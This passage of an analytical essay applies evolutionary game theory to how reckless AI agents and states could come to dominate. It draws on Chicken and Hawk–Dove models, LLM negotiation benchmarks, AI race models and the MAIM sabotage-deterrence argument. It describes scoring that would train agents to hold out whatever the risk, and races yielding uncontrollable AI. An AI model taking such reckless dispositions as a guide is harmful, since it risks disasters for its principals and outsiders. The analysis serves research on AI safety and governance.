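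The proof by Heifetz and colleagues does not cover games like Hawk–Dove, in which players choose between a few fixed actions. In these games a slight distortion may change nothing, but a large one can still help. Suppose some players are openly committed to fighting, and everyone else sees this and yields to them. When the others meet each other, they fight 40% of the time and average 1.2, as before. If a share *f* of players are committed, a committed player averages 4 − 7*f* and an uncommitted one 1.2 − 1.2*f*. The two averages are equal when *f* is about 48%, at only 0.62.

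Visibility therefore helps recklessness spread but does not let it take over. These committed players count as reckless because, when two of them meet, each would do better by yielding.

### Bluffers, mimics and stubborn bargainers

Looking dangerous takes fewer resources than being dangerous, so players can gain by bluffing if opponents yield to those that look dangerous. Maynard Smith and Parker found that bluff will spread when opponents cannot distinguish it from real strength. A mane is a bluff if it makes an animal look bigger without making it stronger. Once bluff is common, an animal's appearance is a less reliable guide to how it will do in a fight.

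An animal that could see through bluff would not necessarily do better. It would win some contests that others misjudge, but it would also treat some contests as even when judging by appearances would have settled them peacefully. If these two situations are equally common, seeing through bluff helps only when the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. When the prize is worth 4 and the harm is 10, it does not help, so a population of bluffers could last.

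Mimics are another threat to reckless players. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants that copy an inefficient strategy when they meet it but cooperate with each other. In Hawk–Dove, such a mutant could fight everyone except its own kind, with whom it would share peacefully and average a payoff of 2. It would do as well as a committed fighter against everyone else, and much better against other mutants. But mutants have to recognise each other, and learning and carrying out a more complicated strategy reduces their payoff. If the reduction is large enough, the simple fighter survives.

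Simplicity also helps explain why stubborn bargainers might exist. Abreu and Gul's model of bargaining assumed that some players are obstinate, without explaining why. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi suppose that rational players suffer a penalty because rationality takes more sophistication. However small the penalty, a stable population must include some stubborn players. Intuitively, if everyone else is flexible, a player that always makes the same reasonable demand can do about as well as a sophisticated one while avoiding the penalty.

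Stability restricts which kinds of stubborn players can coexist, but it hardly limits how much damage they do. According to the working-paper version, outcomes can range from immediate agreement to the loss of everything at stake. Stubborn players are most common when these losses are either negligible or almost complete, so a large number of them could indicate either. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) presents a related model in which stubborn players choose their opening demands. When an opponent is likely to be stubborn, the result is either immediate agreement or a long delay.

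Both models, like Abreu and Gul's, are about delay, so they do not show that a stubborn bargainer would survive if each refusal carried a real chance of disaster.

### Who gets copied

In all the models so far, a player's success depends on its average results. Selection can instead reward only the winner, as when the dominant male in a group fathers most of the young. Economists have long suspected that such contests favour risk-takers. In a patent race, for example, second place earns nothing, so a firm loses little by choosing a research project that will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly.

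Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) found in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* that this is only partly true. In their main model, a large population splits at random into groups of equal size. Each player draws a score from the gamble it is programmed to choose. The highest scorer in each group produces the group's entire next generation.

Suppose players choose between a safe option that always scores 6 and a risky one that scores 10 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise, an average of 3. In a group of ten with one gambler, the gambler wins 30% of the time, three times its fair share of 10%. Each safe player wins 7.8% of the time. With nine gamblers and one safe player, the safe player wins only if all nine gambles fail, which happens 4% of the time. Gambling therefore spreads however common it already is, and the population's average score falls from 6 to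 3.

The same gamble dies out in pairs, because a gambler beats a safe player only 30% of the time. The table shows the long-run result for other group sizes, calculated with Dekel and Scotchmer's model.

| Players per group | Fair share of wins | Long-run share of gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 81% |
| 6 | 17% | 99% |
| 7 or more | 14% or less | 100% |

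In large groups, evolution favours the option more likely to produce the very highest scores, a property Dekel and Scotchmer call "tail dominance". In small groups, how often an option beats the alternative matters more. Their example compares a safe option that always scores 1 with two gambles that also average 1. In pairs, the gamble with a two-thirds chance of scoring 1.5 beats the safe option, but the gamble with a one-third chance of scoring 2.5 loses to it.

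The results are weaker when the whole population competes in one huge tournament. Suppose one option scores 1 or 2 and another scores 0 or 2, with equal probability in each case. The first is clearly better. But in a large population, the winner will almost certainly have scored 2, and both options are equally likely to produce that score. With occasional mutations, the population switches back and forth, spending about half its time with each option. With many small tournaments, the better option takes over.

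Under winner-take-all copying, it doesn't matter how badly a player loses. A gambler that scores 0 leaves no offspring, and neither does a safe player that comes second. The table above would be the same if the gamble's bad outcome were −1,000. Recklessness can therefore spread under this rule even if nobody can see it and no opponent yields to it.

The rule also removes the 40% limit on Hawks. Suppose each member of a group of ten plays one contest against an outsider, and the next generation copies the group's highest scorer, with ties broken at random. When two Doves meet, one takes the whole prize of 4. Somebody in the group almost always scores 4, and a Hawk is always more likely to than a Dove. Starting from 40%, the share of Hawks rises to about 64%, 87% and then 98% over three generations. Once everyone fights, the average payoff is −3.

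### When recklessness spreads, stays a minority or dies out

Reckless players take over when disasters have little effect on which players get copied. This happens if outsiders suffer enough of the harm, or if only the top score in a large group counts. In either case, the severity of the disaster makes no difference as long as the harm falls on those whose fate does not affect selection.

If players are copied according to their average results and bear their own losses, fighters (Hawks) usually settle at an intermediate share of the population, and that share shrinks as injuries get worse. Increasing the loss per injury from 10 to 100 reduces the stable share of Hawks from 40% to 4%, and the share of contests that end in injury from 16% to 0.16%. The average loss from injuries per contest therefore falls from 1.6 to 0.16. Making the commitment to fight visible raises the share of Hawks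 again, provided that others respond by yielding.

Recklessness tends to die out when opponents cannot see it and average results count, because it then harms the reckless player without any compensating benefit. It also fails against opponents that reliably fight back. Among the weak, it disappears if everyone can see who is stronger and strength nearly always decides the fight. This last result holds only if yielding leaves the weak with something worth keeping. Otherwise they become Grafen's desperados, and fighting is their best choice even against a much stronger opponent.

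## How AI agents are selected and whether boldness pays

AI agents have no offspring, but several processes determine which of them become common. As with animals, whether any of these processes favours recklessness depends largely on how much a disaster counts against the agent that helped cause it.

| Process | What it usually rewards | Does a disaster count? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
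| Reinforcement learning | Wins, profit or another goal the developer sets | Only if the developer includes it | Nobody in training, the agent's principal and others later |
| Self-play | The same, against copies of the agent | Only if the developer includes it | The same |
| Leaderboards | Wins or rank | Often no more than a defeat | Nobody, in a simulation |
| Buyers | Low prices and good terms | If the buyer hears about it | The buyer, the other side and sometimes outsiders |
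| Model-choosing software | Average payoff, often minus running costs | If the payoff includes it | The firm that uses the software |

The threshold formula shows how much scoring can affect the risk an agent takes. In the packaging negotiation, the supplier's agent should hold out at a risk of up to 18%. Suppose its developer scores each negotiation only by how much of the disputed money the agent secured. A lapse and a concession then both score zero, and the threshold becomes 100/100, or 100%, so an agent that maximised this score would hold out whatever the risk.

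Games between AI models have used similar rules. Ricci's matches scored mutual destruction the same as defeat, and Payne's tournament counted two accidental all-out nuclear attacks as victories.

### Training on wins or profit

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. If the reward is profit, including the losses from failed talks, training should push an agent towards the level of risk that its principal's payoffs justify. If the reward is winning, training should push the agent to take more risk than that. These predictions follow from the arithmetic, but it is conjecture that the effect would be large in language models, or that a habit learned in a game would carry over to real contracts.

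Training AI agents for profit does not always make them aggressive. Affonso cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs, which were not language models, learned through reinforcement to collude without being programmed to. They learned to compete less aggressively because it was more profitable.

In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself. As the copies become bolder, they meet bolder opponents and crash more often, which should limit boldness just as it limits the share of Hawks. But copies can also avoid crashing by letting their roles decide who yields, for example if the buyer always holds out and the seller always yields. Qwen3-Max may have had a habit like this, since it took 91% of the gains when it bought from its own copy. An agent trained this way would look safe in every test against itself. If it met a seller's agent that had learned that sellers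 hold out and buyers yield, neither would yield, though this danger is also conjecture.

### Leaderboards and simulated businesses

*CATArena* (2025) is a tournament in which AI agents write programs to play board and card games. After each round, the agents study the results and their rivals' strategies, revise their own programs and compete again for a place in the rankings. This resembles the copying of winners in evolutionary models. But when one player loses a board game, the other wins, so a reckless agent does not risk a disaster for both.

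Business simulations are closer to real commerce. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI models run competing vending machines and try to make the most money. A price war can hurt all of them, but it is not much like Chicken, because a rival's price cut usually gives a model more reason to cut its own prices. In Chicken, a driver has more reason to swerve if the other driver refuses to. A model's profit in such a simulation is therefore a poor measure of how much risk of disaster it would accept.

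Even a leaderboard that counts losses in full can miss rare ones. Suppose an agent usually gains 1 point by holding out instead of yielding, but one opponent in 500 also holds out, and the agent then loses 1,000 points. On average, holding out loses about 1 point per match compared with yielding. Over 200 matches, however, the agent has a 67% chance of never meeting such an opponent, in which case it finishes above every agent that yielded.

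Even ordinary differences between models take many matches to detect. Mammadli and colleagues checked how many runs of each pairing they needed to rank two models in the same order as the full 300 runs did, 95% of the time. It took 20 runs in a game about market competition and 200 in one about dividing troops between battlefields.

### What buyers can see

A firm whose contract lapses bears much of the loss itself, so it has good reason to avoid a reckless agent, but it may not be able to recognise one. Participants in Project Deal barely noticed when they had the weaker agent. Buyers who cannot judge agents from experience will probably rely on published results.

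Suppose that in the packaging contests where opponents hold out 20% of the time, one vendor sells an agent that always holds out and another sells one that always yields.

| | Always holds out | Always yields |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from completed contracts | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Contracts that lapse | 20% | 0% |
| Average gain including lapses | −$10,000 | $40,000 |

The first vendor could truthfully advertise more than twice the gain per completed contract, but a buyer who chose on that basis would lose money. The example is hypothetical, but any buyer who compares agents only by the terms of their completed deals could make the same mistake.

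A buyer might also want a bold agent. Heifetz and colleagues showed that a delegate bolder than its principal can do better if the rival sees its boldness and backs off.

Other buyers may end up with an agent with a different disposition when they upgrade for other reasons. A firm that moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have replaced a model that cooperated 50% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games with one that cooperated 6% of the time.

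### What daring earned in Chicken

Mammadli and colleagues directly measured how well bold models scored. Ten models from IBM, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba played single rounds of Chicken against each other, 300 for each pairing. Granite 8B, which almost always dared, came last with 69.6 points out of 100, while the two Granite models that never dared came first and second with just over 87.

The paper does not list the payoffs, but the scores fit a common version of the game: 1 for winning, 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving when the opponent dares, and −10 for a crash. On a 0 to 100 scale, a model that always swerves would score 90.9 when its opponent also swerves and 81.8 when its opponent dares. The two cautious models' scores imply that their opponents dared about 38% of the time.

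With these payoffs, if a share *q* of opponents dare:

- daring earns (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, which is 1 − 11*q*;
- swerving earns −*q*.

Daring and swerving do equally well on average when *q* is 10%, so daring does better only if fewer than one opponent in ten dares. At 38%, daring loses about 3.2 per round and swerving loses about 0.4. If developers copied models according to these averages, daring would become rarer until it reached about 10%.

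The ranking would have reversed if models had been scored by the number of rounds in which they did better than their opponent, a measure Mammadli and colleagues mention. Leaving running costs aside, a model that always swerves can at best draw a round. Granite 8B would have won about two-thirds of its rounds. Selection by wins would therefore favour the most reckless model in the pool, which selection by average payoff would remove.

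The models in the experiment also couldn't build a reputation for boldness. Each model saw only the current round, so no opponent could learn that Granite 8B nearly always dared and start yielding to it. Evolutionary models predict that recklessness fails under these conditions. The result fits that prediction, but it doesn't show what would happen if opponents could look up a model's record.

An agent that does well in one contest can also be a bad choice for another. In the study's market game, two firms each decide how much to produce, and higher output lowers the price for both. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did best in this game but second-worst in Chicken, where its score of 69.9 suggests that it dared in most rounds. A firm that picked it for its profits in the market game would have had one of the available negotiators most likely to crash.

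Buying a larger model would not reliably have avoided the problem. Across all five games, the correlation between model size and score was only 0.37 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

### Software that chooses the model

Mammadli and colleagues then let software choose which of the ten models to send into each round. The software had data on which model it had sent, what that model did and how well it scored, but not on who the opponent was. Over 300 rounds it had to learn which models did well.

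The most successful method overall was one of the simplest. It keeps a running estimate of each model's average score and usually sends the model with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries others. In Chicken it earned 87.4 points, about what a model that never dares would earn, so it had probably learned to send cautious models. Another method, in which Llama 3.3 70B read the record of past rounds and chose a model, earned 80.6. This suggests that it sent daring models more often or took longer to stop sending them.

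Knowing the opponent would have helped only a little. A program that knew which model it faced and had the past results of every pairing earned 88.9. In principle, such a program could send a bold model against opponents that always swerve and a cautious one against the rest. Choosing the bold model would then be good judgement rather than recklessness, at least while the program's information stayed accurate.

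Half of the score these programs learned from was the model's payoff and half was how little the model cost to run, so a crash lowered the score by only half as much as it lowered the payoff. A firm that put more weight on running costs would give crashes even less weight. Mammadli and colleagues acknowledge that expected gain can leave out catastrophic losses, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation, and leave these for future work.

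### Exploitation is not brinkmanship

The best-known evolutionary experiment with language models used a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly in hostile tournaments as a result.

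This might look like evidence that selection favours boldness, but the payoffs matter. In both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, each player either cooperates or defects (in Chicken, cooperating means swerving). *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) gives the order of the outcomes in each game, and only the last two differ:

| For one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Defect while the other cooperates | Defect while the other cooperates |
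| Second | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Third | Both defect | Cooperate while the other defects |
| Worst | Cooperate while the other defects | Both defect |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is both greedier and safer because it protects a player from the worst outcome, whereas in Chicken a player can reach the worst outcome only by defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros's prisoner's dilemma tournaments therefore tested whether models exploit others and let others exploit them. The tournaments provide little evidence of how much risk of a shared disaster a model will accept.

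The same caution applies to some alarming results from simulated conflicts. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Someone attacked in 65% of the 80 basic games, and in every game with a known length of ten periods. When the agents could send each other messages, the rate fell to 42.5%. But the payoffs followed the order of the prisoner's dilemma, so doing nothing while the other side attacked was worse than both attacking. Even an agent that would accept very little risk in Chicken therefore had reason to attack first if it expected that it might be attacked.

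Models do behave differently in the two games. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, gave 15 models realistic high-stakes scenarios, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 379 games of Chicken. They recorded how often each model chose the action that would be best for both sides taken together. These are some of the results:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
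| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |

The figures for Chicken only approximate the rate of swerving, because in some scenarios the total payoff is just as high when only one side yields. Even so, DeepSeek's model almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma but usually made the better joint choice in Chicken. A tournament that favoured it for exploiting others would therefore not necessarily favour a reckless agent.

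### Do newer models dare more?

Most of the models in Affonso's study seldom chose the risky option in two versions of the game Chicken, one of which had a larger penalty for crashing. Affonso suggests this is because training penalises extreme outputs, which is plausible but untested.

The study compares generations of models on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Dispositions can therefore change a great deal from one version to the next, and in opposite directions at different companies. However, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to behaviour in Chicken, so these figures cannot show whether newer models take more risks.

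In Cobben and colleagues' Chicken scenarios, GPT-4o made the better joint choice 88% of the time, GPT-5.1 89% and GPT-5.2 91%, so OpenAI's larger models show no sign of becoming more daring. The small GPT-5 Nano made that choice only 66% of the time. All of these models are now old, and three larger models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

The wording or format of a test may matter as much as the model. Llama 3.3 70B made the better joint choice in 87% of the scenarios in GT-HarmBench, yet it seems to have dared in most of its rounds against the other nine open models. The scenarios described dangers such as military escalation, while the rounds were plain games played for points. If describing the danger made the model more careful, a leaderboard built on abstract games would overstate how reckless it is in a real crisis. Such a leaderboard could also understate the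 recklessness of a model that becomes bolder when the danger is described.

None of these studies isolates the effect of selection on recklessness. Mammadli and colleagues chose between finished models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros changed how common each strategy was without changing the models. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same contests, counting disasters in full for one copy and as ordinary defeats for the other. Researchers would then give both copies new contests with a stated chance of disaster and record the highest risk each accepted before yielding.

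## Capability and risk-taking in the AI race between states

States can compete over AI in two kinds of contest. One is the race to build more powerful systems, in which a state that skips safety work to save time risks creating a system that nobody can control. The other is a crisis between states that already use AI, in which they risk war.

The race differs from Chicken because a state that drops out still suffers if the winner's system goes wrong, whereas a driver who swerves avoids the crash. Dropping out therefore protects a state more when the winner is more careful.

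### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

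A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The team's *enmity*, *e*, is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard's expected payoff from letting it win is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1, so it does better by trying to overtake. By the threshold formula, it would accept a 70% risk of disaster, and overtaking requires a risk only slightly above 60%.

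The leader can prevent this only by being less careful. If it cuts its safety to 0.4, conceding is worth 0.2 to the laggard and overtaking is worth at most 0.2, so the laggard concedes. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
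|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The less capable state never wins the race here, but its resolve, or willingness to take risks, determines how much risk the leader must take to win.

### Whether secrecy makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random from a range. A team can add at most 1 to its score by giving up all safety, so cutting corners matters less when the range of capabilities is wide. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model.

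| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, every close race is dangerous, even between two very capable teams. This is why keeping capabilities private is safer than making them public in the first two rows. The reverse is true in the third row, where capabilities differ little and enmity is lower.

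In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its *decisiveness* parameter sets how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60% of the time when decisiveness is 2, and 98% of the time when it is 20. Teams gain less from cutting corners on safety when luck matters more, so less decisive races are generally safer.

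Luck also changes the case for secrecy. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Above that level, secrecy is safer, as Armstrong and colleagues' older model generally found for this much enmity. Whether rivals should reveal their progress therefore depends on how predictable AI research is, which nobody has measured in these terms.

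States have misjudged their rivals in past arms races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but some scientists were still worried when they tested the bomb. They went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

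These cases are useful as illustrations of the model but weaker as tests, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them knowing how they had turned out, and some fit the model only loosely. For example, they cite the space race as a dangerous close race, but a failed satellite launch would hardly have been a disaster for both superpowers.

### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows why a state may not make the world safer by widening its lead over a rival. In their model, states can wait until they understand a technology better before they use it. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks using the technology early while it is still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

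Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state will use a new system only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. At 12%, the state waits, so the system poses no risk. If researchers reduce the chance to 9%, the state uses the system and the world faces a 9% risk. Once the state is using the system, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two states a simpler choice, to race or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% figure is based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which small leads matter a lot.

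| Harm from catastrophe | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × a safe win | Both race | Both race |
| 2 × a safe win | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 4 × a safe win | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. In the middle row, the laggard raises its chance from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader could race too, but it prefers a safer 62% chance of winning to a higher but riskier one. Both states dislike catastrophe equally, but the weaker one takes the risk because it has less to lose.

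These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues largely because, in the older model, a catastrophe is never worse than the success of a hated rival. When it can be several times worse, a state with a clear lead may pause without any treaty, and the trailing state may pause too. Equal states still need to trust each other, because each wants to pause only if the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, treats the race to superintelligence as this kind of trust problem, and argues that the race would cause a conflict between great powers and that even the winner would risk its own survival.

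### How governments and laboratories weigh the risks

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. But most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and American statements and policies since then have put more weight on the risk of falling behind.

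*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. This resembles the leader's policy in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

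The United States is also trying to hold China back. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If this widens the American lead, the Armstrong model predicts a safer race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts the same only if China ends up too far behind to gamble or is not hostile enough to want to. A hostile China that stayed fairly close behind would have more reason to cut corners.

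Laboratories face a similar choice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organisers of a November statement calling the company unsafe criticised this decision. A developer that pauses alone, like the leader in the middle row of the table above, may lose to a less careful rival. Dropping the promise suggests that Anthropic gave more weight to the danger of losing to such a rival, but it could still choose to pause.

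None of this measures resolve directly. A government may talk about winning to attract investment or discourage a rival, while behaving more cautiously in private. It is also unclear whether both sides are racing. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could help to start one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a related argument by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks competition in military AI fails the usual test for an arms race because spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth seen in real arms races.

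### What AI models advise in a race

Governments may also ask AI models what to do. In GT-HarmBench, a benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, models advise people such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit the country's autonomous weapons or deploy them faster. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast recommended faster deployment. In another scenario, a company is about to release a system that will manage power grids and financial routing, and must choose between finishing its safety work and beating a competitor to market.

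Both scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas, the game that Cobben and colleagues use for capability races. When the same model advised both sides, both sides held back in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas on average, compared with 77% of the games of Chicken. If a government thought a race between two careless states was worse than holding back alone, it would be playing Chicken, and the same models would more often advise it to hold back.

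The models' restraint also depended on how the scenario was described. Adding explicit payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken scenarios made the best joint outcome less frequent by about 11 percentage points. When the models saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, with no story, both sides defected about 91% of the time. An official who summarised a real race as a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the dangers.

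Careful models did worse when a different model advised the other side. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual restraint 44 percentage points less often, on average, against other models than against itself. In Chicken, messages saying that the other side intended to swerve raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, because models on both sides took the chance to go straight. Binding promises to swerve raised it to 38%. The tests covered models from 2025 and earlier, each making a single decision, so they show little about how current models would advise a government over months of competition.

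### Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

AI could change the balance in a nuclear crisis by undermining a rival's second-strike capability, which often depends on hidden submarines and mobile launchers. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could locate and destroy these forces, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

The attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead. Suppose a country has 200 hidden warheads. An enemy that destroys 90% of them still faces 20, and one that destroys 99% faces 2. If missile defences then stop half of those, 10 get through in the first case and 1 in the second. Even Glaser thinks this difference should affect bargaining.

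Such an advantage could greatly increase the attacker's resolve. In the earlier example, the agent would accept only a 0.6% risk of a disaster valued at −1000. If AI limited the damage to −10, the same agent would accept a 30% risk. Kroenig's argument that capability raises resolve would then apply fully, even between large nuclear powers.

James Fearon argues that deterrence will probably hold, because countermeasures could defeat a first strike and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. This seems more likely in the near future, since a defender can build decoys or more launchers, while the attacker must trust a system that it can never fully test before attacking. Rendall and colleagues reply that humans predicting what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas predicting how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason for doubt, but it does not make a successful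 first strike likely.

The fear of a first strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. A state that thinks it is about to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early, which would turn more crises into the kind that Bell and Macdonald call firestorms. AI capability is also harder to count than missiles, and a cyberattack may have disabled some of a state's forces without its knowledge. Both sides could then enter a crisis expecting to prevail, and in Powell's model crises arise from this kind of mutual confidence. But AI could also make nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the pressure to use them early.

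### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects to lose the race might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that this possibility already deters states from seeking dominance. They call this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

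"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it. It predicts that states will therefore disable any project that comes too close, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

MAIM is mainly a claim about resolve. The weaker state must be willing to risk war to stop the leader's AI project, and the leader must believe that it is. Under the threshold formula, the risk the weaker state will accept depends heavily on what it thinks the project will produce. Suppose it values stopping the project at 10 and war at −1000. If it expects ordinary commercial AI, and values letting the project continue at 4, it will accept up to about a 0.6% risk of war. If it expects permanent domination,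 and values letting the project continue at −500, it will accept up to about a 50% risk.

This makes scepticism about superintelligence a serious problem for MAIM. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might do the same if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then, however, there might be little time left to make a threat the leader would believe.

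In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that MAIM, unlike a race, would slow both sides down, but object that it could lead to military escalation. They are particularly worried that AI projects could become well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, because deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

Schelling's account of brinkmanship explains why that would be so unstable. A cyberattack does limited damage and carries a small risk of a wider war, so the weaker state can believably threaten one and then escalate if the leading state carries on. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres carries a large risk from the start, so the leading state may doubt that anyone would order it. The weaker state could try to make the threat more believable by automating it, but a false alarm could then start the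 war. Better security at AI laboratories protects them from theft, but by making cyberattacks harder it could also remove the threats that the weaker state is most likely to carry out. The leading state might then continue because it no longer believed the weaker state's threats, and the weaker state would have to accept defeat or launch the strike.

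## Ways to stop recklessness from paying

Agents may fight because conflict does them little harm, or because they fail to avoid a conflict that harms them a lot. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats both as real possibilities even for artificial general intelligence. If an agent's score doesn't count some of the harm, its designer can change the score or train a different disposition. If both agents already want to avoid disaster but cannot agree on who should yield, better scoring is not enough, and someone has to change the contest or reduce the damage when it goes wrong.

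### Charging for the harm

Suppose a retailer can choose between two agents to negotiate its packaging contracts. The careful agent always settles for an even split of the disputed $100,000. The bold agent holds out for all of it and succeeds 95% of the time, but the other 5% of its contracts lapse. Each lapse costs the retailer $450,000 and costs outsiders, such as food producers with nothing to pack their goods in, another $600,000. The table gives the average score per contract in thousands of dollars.

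| What the score counts | Bold agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completed contracts only | 100 | 50 |
| All contracts, with a lapse as zero | 95 | 50 |
| The retailer's loss from a lapse | 72.5 | 50 |
| The retailer's and outsiders' losses | 42.5 | 50 |

The bold agent scores higher unless the score includes the harm to outsiders. The retailer has no reason of its own to switch agents, because the bold one earns it $22,500 more per contract. As with Hawks whose injuries fall mostly on others, the remedy is to make the retailer pay for the harm.

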